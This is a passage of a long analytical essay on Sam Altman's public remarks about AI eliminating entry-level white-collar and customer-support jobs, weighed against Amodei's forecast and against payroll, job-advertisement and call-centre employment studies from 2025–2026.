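Readers disagreed at once about whether the essay was alarming. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Superintelligence Predictions Include ‘Whole Classes of Jobs’* (Jackson, 2025), published the next day, put the job losses in its headline. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, contrasted the essay with Amodei's 20% unemployment figure and presented it as a message of calm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies who writes as thezvi, thought it much too calm, complaining in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that it was "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine". The last two readings are closer to what Altman wrote.

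Altman had made the same forecast before, in milder words than the June essay's. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, he announced OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 on the same blog. He wrote that AI would create lots of new jobs and improve many others, but that it was "important to be honest" that it would increasingly make some jobs "not very relevant".

Later that month Altman appeared on *Uncapped*, a podcast hosted by his brother Jack. He said that AI could now "do problems that I'd expect an expert PhD in my field to do", and compared it with a top competitive programmer. On 20 June a reporter for Fortune (2025) placed the remark beside Amodei's forecast and Amazon's plans to cut its corporate staff, and asked what jobs would be left for new graduates. In the words quoted, Altman was describing what AI could do in a test, but someone who reads only the headline could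 easily think he had made a forecast about graduates.

### How Altman and Lightcap answered Amodei

On 24 June 2025, Altman and Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, joined the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton for a live recording of their podcast, *Hard Fork*, before about 700 people in San Francisco. One of the hosts correctly described Amodei's forecast as the loss of 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and asked whether Altman and Lightcap agreed. The reply was "No. No, I don't."

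It is not quite certain who said this, because the machine transcript of Hard Fork does not label the speakers. Barchart, a financial website, credits the words to Altman, but a host immediately asked, "Why not, Brad?", as if Lightcap had answered. It would be worth checking the video before quoting the reply.

Altman made his own view clear when he returned to the forecast a few minutes later. He said the "take" that half the jobs would be gone in "a year or two years or five years" was "not how society really works", even if the technology were ready. Society had a great deal of inertia, he said, and in this case that would help. He had dropped the words "entry-level white-collar", so the claim he was rejecting was much bigger than Amodei's. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton, who disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, summed up OpenAI's position as a disagreement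 about how long technology takes to spread through society.

Lightcap objected that OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see companies "wholesale replacing entry-level jobs". This was useful evidence about June 2025 but a weak answer to a forecast that ran until 2030. A firm could also halve its graduate intake without replacing entry-level jobs wholesale, and OpenAI might never hear about it. Lightcap added that the share of Americans working in agriculture had fallen from 40% in 1900 to 2%, and that Microsoft Excel had probably displaced more jobs than anything else in the 20th century. Both examples show an economy absorbing large job losses, but the decline of farm work took more than a century, and Amodei was forecasting losses within five years.

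Earlier in the conversation, Lightcap had predicted that in the age of superintelligence one determined person could start a business with billions of dollars in revenue, because the work of salespeople, engineers and accountants would be "built into the system". He gave no date and expected the change to be gradual. Still, an economy full of such companies would probably hire fewer junior accountants than before.

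One of the hosts objected that junior programmers had written in to say they had just lost their jobs. Altman conceded that some jobs would go, and "maybe" some whole categories of jobs. He had left out that "maybe" in his essay two weeks earlier. He said there was "going to be real pain here" and expected the change to come faster than earlier technological changes had. This is compatible with what he said about inertia, because a change can be quicker than the decline of farming and still take much longer than five years.

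His main argument for optimism was the one he had made about software in India, but this time he gave figures. He said some companies that had expected to need fewer programmers were finding that they needed more. He imagined such a company making 100 times as much product with ten times as many people, and earning only 30 times as much money because prices would fall. In that example, each programmer produces ten times as much, the price drops by 70%, and customers respond by buying 100 times as much. If they bought only five times as much, the company would need half as many programmers as it had at the start. Altman was improvising an illustration, not making a forecast, but the figures show how much his optimism depended on demand growing enormously.

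He then said that entry-level people "will be the people that do the best here", because they were the most fluent with the tools and the most able to think in new ways. This remark matters most for judging his later admission. Lightcap agreed. In his experience, companies really worried about the employee of 30 years' standing who did routine work in a fixed way and would not learn to use AI. So OpenAI's two most senior spokesmen on the subject thought the risk was to late-career workers rather than new ones.

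Young people may use AI better, as they said, but that skill helps a beginner only if a firm hires her, and a firm might prefer to give the tools to its experienced staff. At Snowflake three weeks earlier, Altman had compared AI to junior staff. He did not explain at *Hard Fork* why employers would want more junior people once they had plenty of AI to do junior work.

That evening, Altman also said that he would love to wake up to a drafted reply to every email that had arrived overnight, so that he could approve, edit or reject each one. He did not want the AI to act while he slept. By May 2026 he had tried this kind of help and disliked it, which helps to explain the change of mind he described in Sydney.

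### The remark from July

Altman made his starkest statement of the year later, on 22 July 2025, when he told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that some areas of work were "just like totally, totally gone". He was referring to customer support, which he had also singled out on Fridman's podcast in 2023. The blog post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warn AI will wipe out jobs!* (Apicciano, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and that "entirely new classes of jobs" would come.

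Altman's wording in Washington on 22 July was so close to his wording in June that writers easily confuse the statements. He wrote "whole classes of jobs" in "The Gentle Singularity" on 10 June, and said "whole categories of jobs" on *Hard Fork* on 24 June and "entire classes of jobs" in Washington. He said "totally, totally gone" only in Washington. An article that attributes that phrase to "The Gentle Singularity" turns half a sentence about a distant future into a claim that one occupation is already finished.

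In the same post, the blogger wrote that Amodei had described "a much smaller problem than Altman", although four weeks earlier Altman had dismissed Amodei's forecast as far too extreme. The confusion is understandable, because Altman's language in Washington was more dramatic. But Amodei had predicted large job losses across all office professions, while Altman's "totally, totally gone" applied to one occupation.

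Two days after the conference, Fortune (2025) reported on a long conversation between Altman and the comedian Theo Von, in which Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI but offered a hopeful vision. These July statements show that his tone grew darker in places, but they are not evidence of what he had forecast by the end of June.

### Had he ever published the expectation he gave up?

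In the first half of 2025, as in 2023 and 2024, Altman gave no date or number for the loss of entry-level jobs. The table compares what he withdrew in Sydney with the forecasts that reporters have most often linked to it.

| Statement | What would happen | By when | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 28 May 2025 | AI could eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years | Half of them; unemployment of 10% to 20% |
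| Altman's essay, 10 June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs go away | No date | No number |
| Altman at *Hard Fork*, 24 June 2025 | Some jobs and perhaps whole categories go; entry-level people "do the best" | No date, but not half of all jobs within five years | No number |
| Altman in Washington, 22 July 2025 | Customer support is "totally, totally gone"; entire classes of jobs go | No date for the other classes | No number |
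| Expectation withdrawn, 26 May 2026 | AI eliminates more entry-level white-collar jobs than it did | "By now" | No number |

Only Amodei's forecast is about the same jobs as the expectation Altman withdrew, and Altman had publicly rejected that forecast. In June 2025 Altman had warned about classes of jobs and about pain for the people who lost them, and he took back neither warning in Sydney. Rogelberg's description of the Sydney interview as a reversal of those warnings is therefore inaccurate.

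Altman could have rejected Amodei's forecast and still expected substantial losses. If in June 2025 he privately thought that one in ten entry-level office jobs would disappear by the following May, he could honestly have told the *Hard Fork* audience that the forecast of half in five years was wrong, and then been surprised in Sydney that fewer than one in ten had gone. That expectation is much harder to reconcile with his statement that entry-level people would do best, though he may have meant only those who found jobs. He may also have become more pessimistic after June, or in 2026 he may have remembered his earlier opinion as firmer than it was.

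Altman most likely never had a definite forecast. In Sydney he spoke of his "intuitions", and an intuition about junior staff would fit the comparisons he kept making in 2025 between AI and interns, co-workers and junior employees. He published the comparisons but not the conclusion about hiring, so nobody could have tested that conclusion.

Altman had not published a forecast of entry-level job losses, so his admission does not show that one failed. His public position in June 2025, that society would change too slowly for such losses, was closer to what he reported in May 2026 than the expectation he admitted to. He deserves some credit for that, unless he already expected many first jobs to disappear when he told the *Hard Fork* audience that entry-level people would do best. In that case, he gave young workers a more comforting forecast than the one he believed.

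## Have entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared?

Entry-level white-collar jobs have not disappeared in the United States, where most of the detailed evidence comes from. But young Americans hold noticeably fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than they would if those jobs had grown like others. Researchers disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused, and some say it began in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Altman gave no number, so researchers cannot measure how wrong he was, but they can check whether there were losses and estimate how much AI could have contributed to them.

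### Young workers on the payroll

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They first published their results in August 2025. Their latest version covers the period up to June 2026, a month after Altman's interview with Comyn, so it is a good test of what had happened "by now".

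The study's main sample follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the middle formula from "GPTs are GPTs". They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the rest. The more exposed groups ended with about 89 young workers for every 100 at the start, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the rest.

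The gap was 15% by the same measure in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% for that month and 16% for September, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% therefore exaggerates how fast the gap widened.

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. This counts against an occupation-wide slump as the explanation, because a slump in accounting, for example, should hurt accountants of every age. The difference came from hiring, not from employers getting rid of young staff faster. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, though the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in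 some of these jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. The records separate requests that hand a task to the AI from requests for help with a task the person is still doing. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where people handed over tasks most, but there was no similar fall where they asked for help most. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. It is the study's best evidence that AI has something to do with the decline, although the researchers insist that they have not proved it is the cause.

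The main weakness of the ADP data is that it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. In the ADP data, the difference over the same period was 13.2 points.

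However, the two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore fairly solid for the industries people usually have in mind when they talk about entry-level white-collar jobs, but much less certain for the whole country.

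### How a 19% shortfall can vanish in the total

The table is based on a hypothetical 100,000 workers in November 2022 who match the ADP sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, so this example uses 8,000. About 57% of that age group, or 4,560 people, worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The table applies the study's employment growth rates to each group, including 6% for the whole sample.

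| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed occupations | 4,560 | 4,058 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 3,440 | 3,784 | +10% |
| All other ages | 92,000 | 98,158 | +6.7% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 106,000 | +6% |

Young workers lost 502 jobs in the exposed occupations and gained 344 in the others, so employment in their age group fell by only about 2%. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, there would have been 958 more of them in June 2026, and total employment would have grown by almost 7% instead of 6%. Nobody could detect AI's effect from a difference of that size, because interest rates or immigration can easily change total employment by more.

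The Yale Budget Lab found no AI-related shift in the labour market as a whole, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*. Beginners could still have had a few bad years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement, and employment across all ages grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Jobs that nobody was offered

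In November 2026, the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a much larger figure, saying that the American economy had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would have suggested. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new non-profit that promotes retraining. AI companies have a stake in RAISE US, whose main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

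The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026. If the trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. Roughly 700,000 of that 1.5 million gap comes from a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so is projected growth that never happened. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so this was not a general slump.

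The estimate depends heavily on the trend line used to project employment. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total and built up over roughly seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before anyway, there is no shortfall. The earlier period was also unusual because it included the financial crisis and a very long recovery.

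The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", sounds sure of the cause, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026), the institute had already blamed both over-hiring and automation.

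The 1.5 million figure covers white-collar workers of every age, so it is not a count of lost entry-level jobs. Irwin and Brown's figure for entry-level work is more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Suppose an insurer employs 200 junior analysts. Each year 40 of them leave or are promoted, and it normally hires 40 graduates to replace them. If it hires only 20, it will have 180 junior analysts a year later without having laid anyone off.

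The 20 graduates it would otherwise have hired may not appear in the unemployment figures either. A graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who stays at university for a master's degree usually counts as outside the labour force. Those who look for work and don't find it often cannot claim unemployment benefit, because they have no previous job.

Figures for new graduates fit this account. *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, compares graduates by how exposed their college subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

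An unemployment rate would miss much of that damage. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in June that AI was not the main reason for graduates' troubles, because unemployment had changed little since today's AI tools appeared (Fortune, 2026). That is a fair point about unemployment, but the rate counts graduates as employed even if their jobs are worse than the ones they trained for.

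### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure is only a guess at where AI matters, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is a better test. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) does this with LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, there were 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4% of the firms but, because they were large, about 16% of the jobs in the data.

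From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that later adopted AI and firms that did not. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms, according to the paper's May 2026 version. Senior employment showed no such break. As in the payroll study, the decline came mainly from slower hiring, and it was greater in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' job advertisements for junior staff, but not in those for senior staff.

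Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is closer to a causal test than the payroll comparison because it compares junior with senior staff inside the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hurt the whole firm equally. But companies that recruit AI specialists differ from those that don't, and they may have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors. The study's definition of AI adoption also misses firms whose employees just use ChatGPT. Some of the supposed non-adopters would therefore be using AI too, which would make the measured difference too small.

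The national effect is smaller than the effect at adopting firms. If adopters have 16% of junior jobs and lose 9% of them, the direct loss is about 1.4% of all junior jobs. The total loss would be smaller if other firms hired some of the people the adopters turned away, and larger if undisclosed use of AI also reduced hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that a comparison between firms cannot by itself give a national total.

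The researchers were also puzzled by how early the decline began, since the AI of early 2023 could do few junior jobs reliably. They suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, though the data could not confirm this. If they are right, some young people lost opportunities because of forecasts about AI rather than AI itself, and the jobs may come back if those forecasts were wrong.

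Studies of job advertisements have had mixed results. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior ones. It found no such change in mechanical engineering, where AI was much less useful, which is consistent with AI having caused the fall in software. But researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using advertisements from the same data company, found that junior and senior vacancies had fallen at similar rates in occupations highly exposed to AI. Both could be right, because the second study covers a wider set of occupations, but software would then be a poor guide to other white-collar work.

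### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The New York Fed's result comes from the review of the evidence in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), the main study on the other side. The Decoder was almost certainly referring to this paper when it wrote that a multi-university study had dated the "job crisis among programmers and copywriters" to early 2022. That description is misleading about copywriters, because the paper's unemployment figures cover 22 broad groups of occupations. They combine programmers with other computer and mathematical workers and include no separate figure for copywriters.

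Frank and colleagues used monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each group of occupations in each state, they estimated the risk of being on benefits by dividing the number of claimants by the number of people employed. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and disappeared in some later quarters. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of climbing faster.

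Frank and colleagues acknowledge that benefit claims are a poor way to find people who never got a first job, so they also looked at more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer of the better-paid jobs in general, which suggests a problem wider than AI.

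Other work supports the early date, so ChatGPT did not start the decline. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, mentions two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT appeared. *AI and jobs*, by the blogger engineeringprompts, describes data in which advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked in the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release.

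AI may have prolonged the decline even if it didn't start it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced young workers' employment back to 2018 in a smaller set of firms. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took young workers' relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. If employers had only been correcting their earlier hiring, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

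Frank and colleagues reply that the gap widened gradually, with no jump when ChatGPT came out. That is weak evidence against AI as the cause, because firms also adopted AI gradually and, as they point out, no single date separates the time before AI from the time after it. But they are right that researchers who treat November 2022 as the start of AI's influence will blame AI for other problems that had already begun.

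### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax rules and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which fits the early date well. In Frank and colleagues' model, the shrinking advantage of exposed occupations tracks the interest rate, and once the model includes the rate, ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. But rates stayed high for most of the time chatbots were spreading, so the two effects are hard to separate in any model.

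Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not suit office work. A better argument against interest rates as the main cause is that young workers' position kept worsening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior jobs at AI-adopting firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates. Rates probably helped start the decline, but they don't explain 2025 and 2026 well.

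**Over-hiring** in 2021 and 2022 was worst in technology. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. If over-hiring explained the whole gap for young workers, leaving out technology should shrink it a lot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate of the gap hardly changed when they removed computer occupations, and became only slightly smaller when they removed technology firms instead.

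The **tax rule** is Section 174 of the American tax code. From 2022 it required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of taking it all at once. A firm that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% corporate tax on at least $800,000, a bill of $168,000 or more. A bill that size could stop a small software company from hiring, but Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how many jobs the rule cost. The rule also does little to explain a shortfall outside technology. Congress restored the immediate deduction for American research in July 2025, and the gap has widened since then.

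**Offshoring** is harder to rule out, because none of these studies counts the jobs that firms moved abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have only indirect evidence, from occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which they reasoned would also be hard to send abroad. Young workers' employment still grew more slowly in those of these occupations that were more exposed to AI. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though it may well matter for programmers and call-centre staff.

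Some economists favor remote work as an explanation instead. David Deming of Harvard told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT and that the cause was "more like remote work". The New York Fed found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, presumably because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Adjusting for remote work reduced the estimate in the payroll data only from 17.9 points to 15.2, but other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more.

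Of all the adjustments, the one for education most weakens the case that AI is to blame. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate fell by half, to about 9 points. When they also included interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Or AI may be particularly good at what people learn from books and lectures, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the most exposed young workers also fared worse in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain everything.

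### Less than expected, and partly hidden

AI has probably had some effect on entry-level white-collar jobs. No study has ruled out that it had none, but it would be a large coincidence if causes unrelated to AI explained all the differences in employment between young and experienced workers, between firms that adopted AI and those that didn't, and between work that people hand over to AI and work that they do with its help.

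The evidence fits "less than expected" better, at least if Altman had expected something dramatic. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, that would be far from the half of all entry-level jobs in Amodei's forecast, which has until 2030 to come true. The real effect is probably smaller. When a graduate becomes a warehouse supervisor instead of a junior analyst, employment falls in the exposed occupations and rises in the others, so one missing office job widens the gap twice. The shortfall is also smaller in the national survey than in ADP's records, and part of it surely has other causes. But if Altman had privately expected a loss of only 5% by May 2026, he may not have been wrong.

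Much of the loss is also hidden because it consists of jobs that firms did not offer. Altman spoke of jobs "being eliminated", so someone checking his claim will look first at layoffs, which show little of the loss.

The same studies give less support to Altman's public claim, made to the *Hard Fork* audience in June 2025, that entry-level people would do best. Lightcap thought that people with decades of experience would be the ones in trouble. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations has grown by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 and fallen by 11% among those aged 22 to 25. Altman's claim may still hold for beginners who are hired, because firms that adopted AI promoted their junior staff slightly more often than before. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found that this effect was tiny compared with the fall in hiring.

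## Have whole categories of jobs gone?

None of the occupations that Altman or his colleagues singled out has disappeared. Customer support, his most frequent example, employed roughly a tenth fewer Americans in 2025 than in 2022, but it still employed about 2.7 million. Call centres in the Philippines were adding staff. Employers advertised more software jobs in spring 2026 than a year earlier. Copywriters and translators are too hard to count for a firm answer.

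Altman warned that whole classes of jobs would go away, meaning that employers would no longer hire anyone to do them. The warning doesn't cover an occupation that shrinks for years but remains common, or one that keeps its headcount while its tasks change, as when translators correct a machine's first drafts instead of writing their own. Occupations usually vanish slowly. Office workers have typed their own letters on computers for decades, yet the US still had 40,400 word processors and typists in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, and the bureau expects 26,500 in 2035.

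### Customer support in the United States

The same agency projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5.3%, from the 2,666,000 it counted in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, so most of these jobs would remain. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5% over the same period, and only cashiers and general office clerks to lose more jobs.

The projection may be too optimistic, because the last one was. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* put the number of jobs in 2022 at 2,982,900 and projected a loss of 162,700 by 2032. By 2025 the count was 316,900 lower, almost twice the loss projected for the whole decade. The 2022 and 2025 counts come from different editions, so a change of method may explain part of the drop. Some of the jobs probably moved abroad, and others may have gone for reasons unrelated to AI. But if the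 occupation did lose a tenth of its jobs in three years, losing only another twentieth in the next ten would be a marked slowdown.

AI can reduce the number of customer support agents without coming close to replacing them all. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the Philippine economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites a study in which support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a call centre with a fixed number of issues would need about 87 agents for every 100 it had before. An AI that handles whole calls could eliminate far more jobs.

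Altman thought AI had already reached that point. Just after the words "totally, totally gone", he told the bankers in Washington on 22 July 2025 that a company's customer support bot could now do everything that any of its support agents could do, and that it "does not make mistakes" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). If that had been true at most companies, they would have had little reason to keep paying more than two and a half million people to do the same work.

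### Call centres in the Philippines and India

American job figures don't distinguish jobs lost to AI from jobs moved to places like Manila, so employment in the countries that receive this work is a useful check. If AI were eliminating customer support jobs, call centres in those countries should be losing staff too.

Outsourcing jobs have not disappeared in the Philippines. The country's outsourcing industry grew from 1.82 million workers to 1.9 million in 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2026). Contact centres, which answer customers' calls and messages, and related services added about 60,000 of those workers. They reached a total of 1.68 million, according to the contact-centre industry's own association (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasted the outsourcing industry's growth with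 Altman's "totally gone" forecast.

Growth on this scale rules out a general collapse but, as Punongbayan pointed out, firms might have hired more people without automation. There are signs that they would have. According to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026), employment in the industry grew by 8.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2025, and is forecast to grow by 3.6% in 2026. Ammachchi attributes the slowdown largely to automation and to clients who now pay for results instead of hours worked.

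In July 2026 the industry's main association, IBPAP (2026), said it expected the industry to have between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers in 2028. The bottom of that range is 50,000 below the 2025 figure. Four years earlier the association was aiming for 2.5 million. Punongbayan thought the cut partly corrected an unrealistic target, since reaching 2.5 million from the 2025 level would have taken growth of about 9.6% a year. The industry also faces proposals in Washington to discourage American companies from sending calls abroad, which could reduce hiring even if AI had no effect.

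The Philippine headcount may also include people who have no work. Employers there can put staff on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reported allegations that the American operator TTEC had done this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. However, the former employees who complained blamed the loss of a contract with the telephone company Verizon, so it isn't clear that AI was the cause.

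The evidence from India is gloomier, though less of it is about call centres alone. At the end of November 2026 Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, reported that contact centres were "facing structural pressure" because AI could handle routine enquiries. It also found that companies' revenue was growing without a matching rise in staff, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Business Standard's *AI reshapes non-tech GCC jobs as routine roles see sharp declines* (2026) reported that customer support roles fell steeply in 2025 at the in-house service centres that multinationals run in India.

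India's technology and outsourcing workforce as a whole, about 5.95 million people, is still growing. Angel One's *IT-BPM Hiring to Decline Over 26% in H1 FY27* (2026) reports a research firm's projection of just under 70,000 net additions between April and September 2026, down from 95,000 in the same months of 2025. Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) is more positive, reporting that software exports have risen from 3.3% of national income before the pandemic to 5.2%. But if Nasscom is right about revenue and staff, export revenue could keep rising while call centres shrink.

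The broadest figures come from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, which estimated in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since at least 2009. The decline started in high-income countries, so it is compatible with continued growth in the Philippines.

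Revelio also has stronger evidence than the fall itself that AI is involved. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump is an unlikely cause because it would probably have hurt both, but the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

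A loss of 5.3% in about two and a half years is roughly 2% a year, and at that rate the occupation would take more than 30 years to halve. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, though, and the most recent quarter had the steepest fall so far. Even a slow decline can leave workers worse off. Revelio found that about one in nine of those who moved to other work got the better-paid jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

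Slok, the Apollo economist, has argued the opposite, that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion by making each call cheaper (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). His argument fits the Philippines in 2025, but not Revelio's worldwide total.

### Salesforce, Klarna and the companies that never hire

Salesforce, an American software company, made the best-known cut. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs* (Roche, 2025) reported that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, boasted in September 2025 of cutting 4,000 support staff. He said the team had gone from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, a cut of 44%. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so Benioff was also advertising a product. Even so, his figures describe a large cut at one employer, with about 5,000 people still in an occupation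 that Altman had called gone two months earlier.

A year later, Salesforce was more reassuring about outsourcing workers, telling the Philippine press that AI would automate repetitive work and free them for more complex tasks (Calimag, 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*). That may well happen to those who keep their jobs, but judging by Salesforce's own experience, there could be many fewer of them.

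In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. On the morning of 28 February, after the announcement, the world's largest call-centre company lost more than a quarter of its market value, according to the essay *AI could keep poor countries poor*. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cutting costs and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

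The figure of 700 measured an amount of work, not the number of people dismissed. Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms, so any lost jobs would have been mostly at those firms. Klarna kept the assistant when it rehired people, so the rehiring did not undo the automation. The company had found that its customers sometimes wanted to deal with a human, which is a reason to have a smaller support team rather than to restore the old one.

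Comyn's bank similarly reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service roles. Roche reported that the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of companies would abandon their plans to reduce support staff. But in late 2026, call-centre operators were still planning to save money with AI. Revelio noted that TP aimed to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor of TP, thought AI agents could lower the cost of support by 25% to 50%.

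Counting cuts and rehiring also misses companies that never employ support staff. In March 2026 Altman described Indian entrepreneurs who were trying to build "zero person" startups, with AI doing the programming, legal work and customer support (Fortune, 2026). These startups displace workers only if they would otherwise have hired people. In Washington he had told the bankers about an Uber driver who let ChatGPT answer his small firm's support emails because he couldn't afford to pay anybody. No support agent lost a job in that case, but a startup with money would probably have hired one.

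### Software developers

Altman never forecast that programming jobs would disappear. In the same answer that predicted the loss of customer support jobs, he said that programmers were now ten times more productive and that their pay in Silicon Valley was rising extremely fast. He expected the world's demand for software to keep them busy.

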